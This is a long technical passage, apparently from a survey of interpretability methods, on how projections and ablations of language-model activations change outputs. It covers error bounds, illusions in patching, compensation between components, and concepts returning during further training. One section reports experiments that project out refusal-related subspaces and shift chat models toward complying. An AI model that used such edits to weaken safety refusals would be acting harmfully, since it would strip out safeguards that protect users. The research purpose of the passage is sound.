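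Bounding the cross-layer remainder requires a limit on how strongly the attention heads between the edited layers respond to a change. A head gives each token j a weight pⱼ and outputs a, the weighted average of the tokens' content vectors vⱼ = Vxⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's normalised activation. The weight depends on the dot product of a query q, computed from the current token, with a key Kxⱼ. If xⱼ belongs to an earlier token, the Jacobian of a with respect to xⱼ is

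pⱼV + pⱼ(vⱼ − a)(Kᵀq)ᵀ/√m,

where m is the dimension of the query. The first term is the change in what the head copies from token j, and the second is the change in how much attention it pays to it. The largest singular value of this matrix is therefore at most pⱼ(σ₁(V) + σ₁(K)‖vⱼ − a‖‖q‖/√m).

Khemais tested this bound at twelve sites in the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found no violations. The bound was 12 to 111 times larger than the estimated response. A version computed only from the weights was typically 170,000 times larger. The true excess may be smaller, because the estimates used only 24 random perturbations per site, which are unlikely to come near the most sensitive direction in a space of 1,536 dimensions. The paper does not multiply the bounds across layers or claim that the product would be useful.

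The same paper tests Qwen for collapse, interaction, and disagreement between patching and ablation on five pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the model to name the recipient of an item, but the giver and recipient are swapped between them. For each pair, Khemais used activation patching to select six heads or MLPs, then set their entire outputs to zero. This reduced the difference between the two scores to between 17% and 40% of its original size in four pairs, and to 76% in the fifth.

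Patching and ablation had different effects in all five pairs. Only three of the selected sets contained both a head and an MLP. For those, the interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the combined size of the separate effects. None of these heads and MLPs shared a layer, so the results don't test the single-layer theorem.

### Worst-case bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y. If the layers after an edit have Lipschitz constant K, projecting a subspace out of h changes the output by at most K‖Qh‖, where Qh is the removed component. This guarantee about behaviour holds for every input and every removed subspace.

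For a single matrix, K is its largest singular value. Computing K exactly for a whole network is hard, so researchers usually multiply the layers' constants to get an upper bound. This bound can be far too high, because the layers may not all stretch the same input by their maximum amounts. For example, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) each have Lipschitz constant 10, so the bound for applying one after the other is 100, but their product is the identity matrix, whose constant is 1. With 50 such pairs in a row, the bound is 10¹⁰⁰ and the true constant is still 1.

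Residual connections make the bound grow with depth even when the function each layer adds doesn't amplify changes to its input. If a layer computes h + f(h) and f has Lipschitz constant 1, the layer's constant can be as large as 2. For 80 such layers, the bound is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its sensitivity grows without limit as its inputs get larger. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that all existing upper bounds therefore restrict the inputs to a bounded region. RMS normalisation keeps attention's inputs bounded, but its own Lipschitz constant is large. When its input is close to zero, it multiplies small changes by up to 1/√ε, where ε is the tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁶, each normalisation step can multiply small changes by up to 1,000.

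In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that do have finite Lipschitz bounds. They modified attention and the residual connections, removed the normalisation layers and limited the singular values of the weight matrices throughout training. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

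A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for predicting the effect of a projection, but the network may be far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of its activations was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary network. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case.

Bounds can be tighter if they only need to hold near a particular input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with a bounded set of perturbations and compute a set that contains every activation the perturbations could produce in later blocks. They can then certify, for instance, that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout the set. These certificates concern attention inside the network rather than its final output.

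### Proofs for small transformers

Knowing what a network's weights do can also lead to tighter bounds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has only 16.8 million possible inputs, so testing them all gives the exact accuracy, but exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible for larger tasks. The table compares it with shorter proofs, averaged over the 151 models.

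| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Test only combinations of up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the rest | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a low-rank approximation of attention | 67.5% | 4 million |

The low-rank approximation works because the matrix that determines attention has a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second-largest of about 13. The component with the largest singular value makes the head attend more to larger numbers. The proof keeps this component and assumes that the remainder takes the values that would most reduce the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, whereas an ordinary ablation sets the remainder to zero or its mean and measures the effect.

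That attention matrix is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately and combined the worst-case errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial. The same problem inflates Lipschitz bounds. They avoided it by approximating the whole product at once, but they suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

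The argument holds for any weights in the same architecture, so one could project a direction out of a weight matrix and repeat the calculation to get a guarantee for the edited model. That guarantee might well be trivial, because it relies on structure that the original model learned.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work has extended compact proofs to models trained on modular addition and related group operations, which are more interesting tasks but still far from language modelling. The main obstacle is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores deriving them from a sparse crosscoder, which breaks activations down into learned features.

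### A local estimate

For small edits, we can estimate the change in output instead of bounding it. Let δ be the change to an activation, which for a projection is −Qh. Picozzi estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit as

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ.

The output Fisher metric is G = JᵀHJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the edited one, and H is the covariance matrix of the token vectors w, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. J carries the change through the remaining layers, and H converts it into a change in the prediction. The estimate has no term proportional to δ because KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative. The error shrinks with the cube of δ's size, so for small enough edits, halving δ cuts the estimate to a quarter and the error to about an eighth.

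Picozzi tested the formula in 99 settings, covering 11 models from six families at three depths each. The formula had no fitted parameters, and the ratio of measured to estimated divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. These tests used deliberately small changes to the activations.

A full projection may be too large for the estimate to hold. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.9. If an edit changes the difference between the two tokens' scores by x, the estimate is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × x².

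| Change in score difference | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| −4 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| +4 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

The estimate is nearly right for the small change. For the large ones, it is half the true value in one direction and more than twice the true value in the other. The estimate is the same for δ and −δ, so it can't distinguish the two directions. In a deep network, J can also change along the way from h to Ph, which is another source of error. When κ = 0.6, the removed part is 60% as long as the activation, so there is little reason to expect the local formula to be accurate.

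Picozzi used the metric to predict how much less an update guided by G would disturb a model's other outputs than an ordinary update with the same intended effect, and saw a similar drift. Averaged over models, the measured advantage was 92% of the prediction for the smallest of three intervention sizes, 86% for the middle one and 76% for the largest.

Some complete ablations seem to fall within the formula's useful range. In Pythia-410M, Picozzi set individual features from a sparse autoencoder to zero in 303 tests. The estimated divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. This means the estimate put the ablations in almost the right order, but not necessarily that it got their sizes right. To check the size for a particular projection, one can remove a tenth of Qh, then half, then all of it, and see whether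 the measured divergence grows with the square of the fraction removed.

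## Why measured effects differ from the amount removed

One can calculate exactly how much of an activation or weight matrix a projection removes, but that amount is a poor guide to the effect on the output. The output may depend on a direction that contains almost none of the activations' variance and be unaffected by one that contains most of it. Later components can also offset the removal, and an edit can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

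### The cost of removing one direction

Thrash and colleagues estimate how much a model's predictions change when one projects a single direction u out of the residual stream. Let x be a token's activation, and let Hₓ be the matrix that measures how sensitive the next-token distribution is to small changes in x. (Hₓ corresponds to the metric G in Picozzi's estimate, not to the matrix H there.)

1. Projecting out u changes x by −(u·x)u.
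2. For small changes, the KL divergence is therefore about ½(u·x)²(uᵀHₓu).
3. Replacing Hₓ with its average H over many tokens, and averaging (u·x)² over the same tokens, gives ½(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu).

C is the average of xxᵀ, so uᵀCu is the mean squared component of the activations along u, which equals the variance if the mean is zero. The other factor, uᵀHu, is the output's sensitivity to movement along u. The table shows the effect of removing each of three directions when C = diag(10, 0.1) and H = diag(0.0002, 0.2).

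| Removed direction u | uᵀCu | uᵀHu | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 5.05 | 0.1001 | 0.25 |

The direction (0, 1) contains only 1% of the activations' mean squared length, but removing it has ten times the effect of removing (1, 0), which contains the other 99%. Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) has a far larger effect than removing either. Projecting it out turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), so the large variation in the first coordinate, which hardly affects the output, now changes the second coordinate, which affects the output much more.

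The third step of the derivation ignores the relationship between a token's activation and its sensitivity. Suppose half the tokens have (u·x)² = 2 and zero sensitivity along u, while the other half have no component along u and a sensitivity of 2. The estimated effect of removing u is then zero for every token, but the formula, which multiplies the averages, gives ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The formula also leaves out interactions between tokens and between layers.

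Thrash and colleagues find the direction u whose removal has the least effect by using the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers a and b is the smallest value of ¼(τa + b/τ)² over all positive τ. This u is therefore an eigenvector of τC + H/τ with the smallest eigenvalue, for the best choice of τ. For several directions at once, the same method minimises an upper bound on the effect.

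SliceGPT minimises uᵀCu alone. When each method removed 30% of the residual stream's dimensions from Llama 3.2 3B, SliceGPT raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average prediction loss) from 11.76 to 57.17, and the output-aware method raised it to 30.14. In a more direct test, Thrash and colleagues kept the size of the activation error fixed and changed only its direction. Errors in directions with higher estimated sensitivity generally caused a larger KL divergence.

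The measured effect of removing a subspace also depends on the text used to estimate it. In three of four settings on Llama 3.1 8B, optimising the removed subspace further on the calibration text slightly increased the KL divergence on Wikipedia text, from 0.882 to 0.918 in one case.

### Small singular values

How much a singular value contributes to a layer's output also depends on how large the inputs are in its direction. If W = diag(10, 1) and typical inputs have components of size 0.1 and 5, the outputs have components of size 1 and 5. Deleting the smaller singular value removes about 96% of the squared output.

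Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such cases using random matrix theory, which predicts the range of singular values for a matrix of independent random entries. Values outside that range suggest that training has changed the matrix. In BERT and the Pythia language models, some MLP matrices had outliers both above and below the range. The input directions of these outliers, including the small ones, aligned much more closely with eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix than the other input directions did.

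They then sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices by size into ten equal groups and set one group at a time to zero in every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. But in the MLP's reading and writing matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing some of the middle groups, even though it changed the matrices less.

Removing small singular values can also improve a model's performance on a task. *The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which truncates selected weight matrices to a lower rank without further training. Truncating one matrix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%, with most of the gains on facts that were rare in the training data. When the researchers kept only the small components of the matrix,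 the model tended to give a wrong answer of the right kind or a common word such as "the", which suggests that these components had been interfering with the correct answer.

The same edits slightly worsened GPT-J's general text prediction, raising perplexity from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. LASER searches for the matrix, layer and rank that give the best result, and truncating early layers tended to hurt performance. LASER's success therefore doesn't imply that small singular values are usually noise.

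Staats and colleagues suggest that the conflicting findings depend on whether the model was fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) before or after the removal. When they removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned it on yes/no questions, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they fine-tuned first. This can't be the whole explanation, because small singular values also mattered for Pythia's text prediction without any fine-tuning. The choice of matrix and the measure of performance matter too.

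Even keeping every singular value does not preserve what a matrix does. The identity matrix and the matrix that swaps two coordinates both have singular values 1 and 1, but only the identity leaves every input unchanged. Feng and Li's scrambling experiment shows the same for trained attention heads. The trained version came closer to TT = αT than the scrambled one in 98.64% of heads, and the median difference was positive in all 268 layers. But Feng and Li measured a property of the weights and did not run the scrambled models, so their experiment doesn't show how much predictions would have changed.

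Concepts may lie mainly in directions with little spectral weight. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, compared 27 concept directions, such as male versus female, with the covariance of the token vectors that a model uses to score the next word. They ranked the covariance matrix's eigenvectors from highest variance to lowest and counted how many were needed to account for half of a concept direction's squared length. Averaged over 17 models, those eigenvectors held 92.6% of the variance, compared with 75.8% for random directions. The gap varied between models, and Llama 3.2 3B showed essentially none. These variances describe token vectors rather than activations, so they are not the uᵀCu of the pruning formula.

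### Apparent self-repair

Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, but deleting it lowers the score by only 2. Other components must have raised their total contribution by 1. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts. When one attention layer was ablated, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might therefore encourage compensation. The paper also reports that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token.

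Researchers have often described such compensation as repair, in which a backup becomes active when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating component was already opposing the main one, and that ablation releases this opposition.

Deleting the main component once can't show whether a second component is a backup or was already active but cancelling itself out. Suppose the second component contributes 0 before the deletion and 1 after it. It could be an idle backup that switches on. It could also always add 1 from its own sources and subtract up to 1 in proportion to the main component's signal. Reducing the main component to half strength would distinguish the two. The second component would contribute 0.5 if it subtracts in proportion to the signal, but still 0 if it is a backup that switches on only after a failure.

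Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models from different families whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values, which they describe by a dose λ:

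- At λ = 1, a neuron keeps its original value.
- At λ = 0, it takes the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements.
- At λ = −1, it takes its value on the other statement.

At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by replacing the direction's activation with its value on the paired statement, at the matching dose, and recording the drop in the correct answer's lead. They then fitted the line

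contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the response to the core neurons. A negative γ means that the direction opposes the core signal, which makes it a counterweight.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B lowered the correct answer's lead by 2.1 in the unedited model and raised it by 3.9 at the other end of the tested range. At negative doses the core neurons push the output toward the wrong answer, so a counterweight helps the correct answer by opposing them.

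The best evidence for distinguishing the accounts comes from testing the fitted lines at new doses. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then measured contributions at ½ and −½. The lines' predictions were typically off by 9% of a direction's range of response, and they explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A sudden switch would have left the contribution flat and then changed it abruptly. Many of the directions also contributed against the correct verdict before any ablation, which an idle backup would not do.

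The size of γ also tended to increase with the alignment between a direction's reading weights and what the core neuron writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence, because the same alignment predicted the direction's effect in the unedited model about as well.

These results count against a sharp switch but not against a backup that responds smoothly. The response also levelled off beyond λ = −1. The main experiment covers one task and one answer token, and the researchers chose directions that write words related to truth or falsehood. They also tested GPT-2 Small on a task of working out who receives an object. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

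*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) instead removes a main circuit and looks for previously weak components that have become important. In the example above, this test would detect the second component under either account, because its contribution rises from 0 to 1. The method can therefore find compensating components, but it does not show whether they were inactive beforehand.

### The dormant-pathway illusion

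An intervention can also have a large effect along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this for activation patching. In their example, a network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and combines them with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The first value varies but has weight 0, and the second has weight 2 but is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output.

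Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and the patch makes its component along v match that of (5, 0, 5):

1. The two components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
2. Adding 4/√2 times v changes the activation by (2, 2, 0), to (3, 2, 1).
3. The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch produces exactly the output it would if v carried the signal. Patching the first or second value alone has no effect. The patch works because the first value varies and the second affects the output. Removing the diagonal direction in the pruning example was harmful for the same reason.

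Projection can mislead in the same way. Removing v from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. A researcher could easily conclude that v carries all the information about x, although the third coordinate, which does carry it, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. They trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream to transfer information about the order of the names. The table shows how much patching reduced the correct name's lead over the other name. A value of 100% means the lead fell to zero, and a negative value means it grew.

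| What they patched | Reduction in lead | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP's writing matrix can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

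Keeping only the part of the MLP direction that could reach the output removed most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP did not help. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Such illusions may well be common in MLPs. GPT-2 Small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output, though they can still vary with the input.

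The paper's longer version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), also points out that a patch can decouple subspaces that normally change together. The shorter version shows that for every patch along a single MLP direction, there is a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at the patched token. A weight edit can therefore change a fact that a model recalls even if the edited layer never stored that fact.

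### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a representation can be spread over several directions, including some that don't affect later layers, because the directions in which a layer's activations vary need not match the ones that later layers use.

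They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the three-value network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and patching it gives 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8, which loses 80% of the effect.

This result depends on the vector's length. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, patching along it gives the full 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss. The illusory direction v also gives 5 when we rescale its readable part, because a network with one output reads only one direction, here (0, 2, 1). Both directions therefore give the same test result in this small network, which supports the reply's conclusion for a different reason. An MLP that writes to hundreds of dimensions would be a more meaningful test.

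Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from real models, where the MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of predictions. They see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut its lead by about 50% without changing the prediction. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have fitted only that pair.

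The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. A direction that changes the output when patched is useful for controlling a network, but claiming that the network normally uses it also requires evidence from unedited runs. Both groups found that the residual stream carried the order of the names much more clearly than the MLP did, and Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because all later layers have to read from it.

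### Activations outside their usual range

Setting an activation to zero does not always make it neutral. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false counterpart. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, these values are doses of 1 and −1, the neutral midpoint is 9, and zero is a dose of −9. If the neuron adds its dose λ to the score, removing its information about truth by setting it to the midpoint lowers the true statement's score by 1, but setting it to zero lowers that score by 10.

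In general, replacing the neuron's value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint for the pair and Δ is the value on the other statement minus the original value. Mean replacement is close to neutral on average if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements. But it can be far from neutral for individual pairs, especially when Δ is small. In the example, a dataset mean of 6 would correspond to a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues found that both zero and mean replacement produced some doses well outside the range from −1 to 1, so the size of the intervention differed from one statement to the next.

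Replacing several coordinates with their means can also produce a combination that never normally occurs. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no day lies. Replacing a single coordinate can cause the same problem. Suppose activations are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a later neuron computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is zero for both. Setting x₁ to its mean of zero turns (1, 1) into the new combination (0, 1), and the neuron outputs 1.

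Replacing a coordinate with its value from another randomly chosen input keeps that coordinate realistic, but can still produce an unusual combination of coordinates, such as (−1, 1) here. A large effect after any of these replacements may therefore reflect the network's response to unfamiliar activations as well as the loss of information.

### Side effects on overlapping concepts

If the angle between two concepts' unit vectors is θ, projecting out one removes a fraction cos²θ of the other's squared length. That fraction is 3% at 80 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees and 75% at 30 degrees.

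Projecting out one direction in d dimensions removes, on average, 1/d of a random direction's squared length, or 0.024% when d is 4,096. But across 100,000 random concept directions, the losses would add up to about 24 times the squared length of a single one.

Subspaces for related concepts overlap far more than random subspaces do. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for five kinds of request that chat models may refuse, including requests for copyrighted material and for help with deception. Earlier work had found that a single direction captures much of a model's tendency to refuse, but this paper represented each kind of request by a two-dimensional subspace, fitted to the differences between activations on prompts that encouraged the model to comply and prompts that encouraged it to refuse.

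The researchers compared two subspaces by averaging cos²θ over their principal angles, which gives 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. They first removed two directions associated with the overall decision to refuse or comply, since these would make all the categories look alike. They then projected out one category's subspace and measured how this changed the model's preference between refusing and complying, calculated as a difference in log-probabilities.

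| Model | Average overlap | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing one category's subspace affected the other categories almost as much as its own. Random two-dimensional subspaces overlapped by only about 0.0005 on average, close to the theoretical value of 2/d.

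Overlap nevertheless predicted the size of side effects poorly. Some pairs with high overlap affected each other only weakly, and some with low overlap had strong effects. The correlation between overlap and effect size was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B. Overlap also can't explain why effects were often asymmetric, since cos²θ is the same in both directions. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexual requests, but the reverse effects were small.

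The effects were generally larger when the removed subspace was closer to the directions associated with the decision. This resembles pruning, where the change depends on both the amount removed and the output's sensitivity to it. Another, simpler reason for the weak correlation is that Sharma and colleagues measured overlap after removing the decision directions but projected out subspaces fitted before that step. The edits could therefore remove part of the shared decision signal, which the overlap score leaves out.

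### What random-subspace controls can establish

Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension shows how much damage a projection does when the subspace has no particular relation to the concept. In the experiment on refusals, the fitted subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times as large as random ones, so deleting just any two dimensions would not have had the same effect. A convincing comparison uses many random subspaces, because one draw may happen to overlap with an important direction. The probability that a fitted subspace has a larger effect than all of 99 random ones by chance is 1 in 100.

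Comparison with a random subspace does not show that the fitted subspace represents the intended concept. Projecting out k random directions in d dimensions removes, on average, k/d of the activations' mean squared length, which is 0.05% for two directions in 4,096 dimensions. If the fitted subspace contains 5%, projecting it out removes 100 times as much, and for small edits we would expect roughly 100 times the effect if the network were equally sensitive to both. A fairer control removes the same amount in unrelated directions. Punglia and colleagues' high-variance control served a similar purpose.

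Removing equal amounts from two subspaces can still change behaviour by different amounts, because the network may be more sensitive to one than the other. Subspaces fitted to other concepts can serve as controls, because the network has learned to use them too. If removing them changes the target behaviour just as much, the original subspace isn't specific to its concept, even if removing it has a far larger effect than removing any random subspace.

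A control can also keep the spectrum fixed and randomise only the directions. Acharya and colleagues tested whether a particular covariance matrix helps to translate concept directions from one language to another. Using the matrix improved on a simpler method in 50.3% of 68 comparisons. When they kept its eigenvalues but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, it improved on the simpler method in 51.0%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.95), so they found no evidence that the original eigenvectors helped.

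## Whether a removed concept stays removed during further training

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that the network's weights stay fixed. If training continues after an edit, the guarantees that still hold depend on how the researcher made it.

If a researcher edits the weights only once, by replacing a writing matrix W with PW, further training can make the matrix write into the removed subspace again. If the projection stays in the network as a fixed step, its output never has a component in that subspace, however long training lasts. Even then, linear probes may become able to read the concept again. They failed after the projection because the class means had differed only inside the removed subspace, and further training can make the means differ outside it.

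Unlearning experiments show that further training can easily reverse one-off edits. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased individual clauses from networks trained on logical formulas, using methods other than projection. Later training on unrelated clauses could restore the erased ones, and the weights consistently moved back along the line of the original edit, which random drift would not explain. In language models, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* attributes part of the problem to editing only the MLPs, which leaves knowledge in the token embeddings. Across 18 concepts, also editing the embeddings reduced the accuracy regained through relearning by up to 33% for existing methods and up to 50% for the paper's own variant.

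### How the first gradient step rebuilds a concept

Keeping the projection in place during training makes it harder for a network to use the removed concept again, but the network can still learn to do so. In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly this happens in a two-layer linear network. The input consists of some core features and one unwanted concept c, all uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder W turns the input into a hidden vector, a fixed projection P removes the direction that encodes c, and the prediction is the dot product of a readout w with the projected vector. Let q be the column of W that multiplies c, and let β be the coefficient of c in the best linear predictor of the target. The loss is half the squared error.

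1. Before the ablation, the error of a fully trained network is uncorrelated with c. Otherwise, changing c's coefficient slightly would reduce the loss.
2. An exact ablation deletes the term βc from the prediction. The error, prediction minus target, now contains −βc, so the average of the error times c is −β.
3. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to q is this average times Pw, or −βPw. A step with learning rate η therefore adds ηβPw to q.
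4. The concept's effective coefficient in the prediction is Pw·q. This was zero after the ablation, and the step raises it to ηβ‖Pw‖².

For example, let the target be x + 2c, the hidden vector (x, c) and the readout (1, 2). Projecting out the second coordinate leaves the prediction x and the error −2c. With η = 0.05, a single step changes q from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), and the prediction becomes x + 0.1c, which restores 5% of the concept's influence.

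The coefficient grows in proportion to the learning rate, the squared length of the surviving readout and the concept's usefulness for the task. None of these depends on how thoroughly the ablation removed the concept, so even a perfect ablation doesn't delay the recovery. The surviving readout can't be close to zero, because the network needs it for the core features.

The projection P blocks all gradients along the removed direction, so the old component of q stays at 1. The new component lies along Pw, which the readout already uses for the core feature, so a second projection to remove the concept would also hurt performance on the task. For example, if q had reached (1, 1), projecting out that direction would halve the core feature's contribution to a readout along the first coordinate.

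In a residual network, every layer before the projection receives the same push to rebuild the concept.

Training to convergence restores the concept's full influence, but a short run may not. If the core features correlate with the concept, the network can recover some of its accuracy by relying more on them. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified version of the model with constant learning rates. When 2% of the extra loss remains, the concept has regained 53% of its influence if the correlation is 0.95, and roughly 85% if there is no correlation. They conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining.

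### Birds and backgrounds

A model can represent the background without relying on it. For example, a bird classifier could represent the background in detail and still give the same answer whenever only the background changes. Projection, LEACE and INLP are meant to remove a concept from the representation. Fel and colleagues compared them with penalties meant to reduce the model's reliance on the concept.

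The training set has 2,066 images, in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. A classifier can therefore fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The test set shows 256 other birds on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background, so a classifier that uses only the background scores zero.

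The simplest penalty adds a multiple of the average of (∇s·v)² to the training loss. Here s is the classifier's score, v is a unit vector along the background direction, and ∇s·v is how fast the score changes as the activation moves along v. The "gradient × input" version multiplies ∇s·v by the activation's own component along v before squaring. The "shuffle" version replaces that component with another image's and penalises the squared change in score. For a linear readout w, all these penalties are zero exactly when w·v = 0.

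The researchers estimated v by showing DINOv2, a pretrained image network, 64 birds on both backgrounds and taking the difference between the average activations for each background. This requires background labels but no bird labels. They re-estimated v every 100 steps while training all the network's weights. The table shows how well probes could detect the background afterwards.

| Method | Target | Edit at the last layer | Edit at layer 9 |
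|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | reliance | frozen probe still works | frozen probe still works |
| Gradient × input penalty | reliance | frozen and refitted probes degrade | frozen probe still works |
| Projection, LEACE, INLP | representation | frozen and refitted probes degrade | frozen probe fails, refitted nonlinear probe works |

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. Penalties at layer 9 raised it to between 85.9% and 93.8%, higher than the erasure methods did, and the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1.0.

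When the researchers instead froze DINOv2 and trained only the classifier, the erasure methods were about as accurate as the penalties. This fits the derivation, since a frozen encoder can't rebuild the removed concept.

In the frozen network, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. With gradient × input, the difference between the means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the direction of a logistic probe. The direction from least-squares regression did worse, at 61% to 63%. Activations move along the difference between the means when the background changes, so the readout has to be insensitive to that direction. A probe's direction also depends on how the activations vary for other reasons.

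### How the covariance carries the background

LEACE at layer 9 removed the background from the class means, but the network still represented it. At that layer, the frozen linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and the refitted linear probe had 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The linear probes worked again within two layers.

Fel and colleagues found that the covariances of the land and water activations pointed in different directions. For example, suppose a core feature a is 1 or −1, and the network computes a second coordinate b that equals a on land and −a on water. The activations (a, b) are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on land, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on water, so they lie along different diagonals. Each coordinate has mean zero and variance 1 on both backgrounds, so you can't tell the background from either coordinate alone, but the covariance between them is 1 on land and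 −1 on water.

A ReLU layer can make this difference linearly decodable. Two neurons can together compute |a + b|, which is 2 on land and 0 on water, so a linear probe after the layer can recover the background perfectly.

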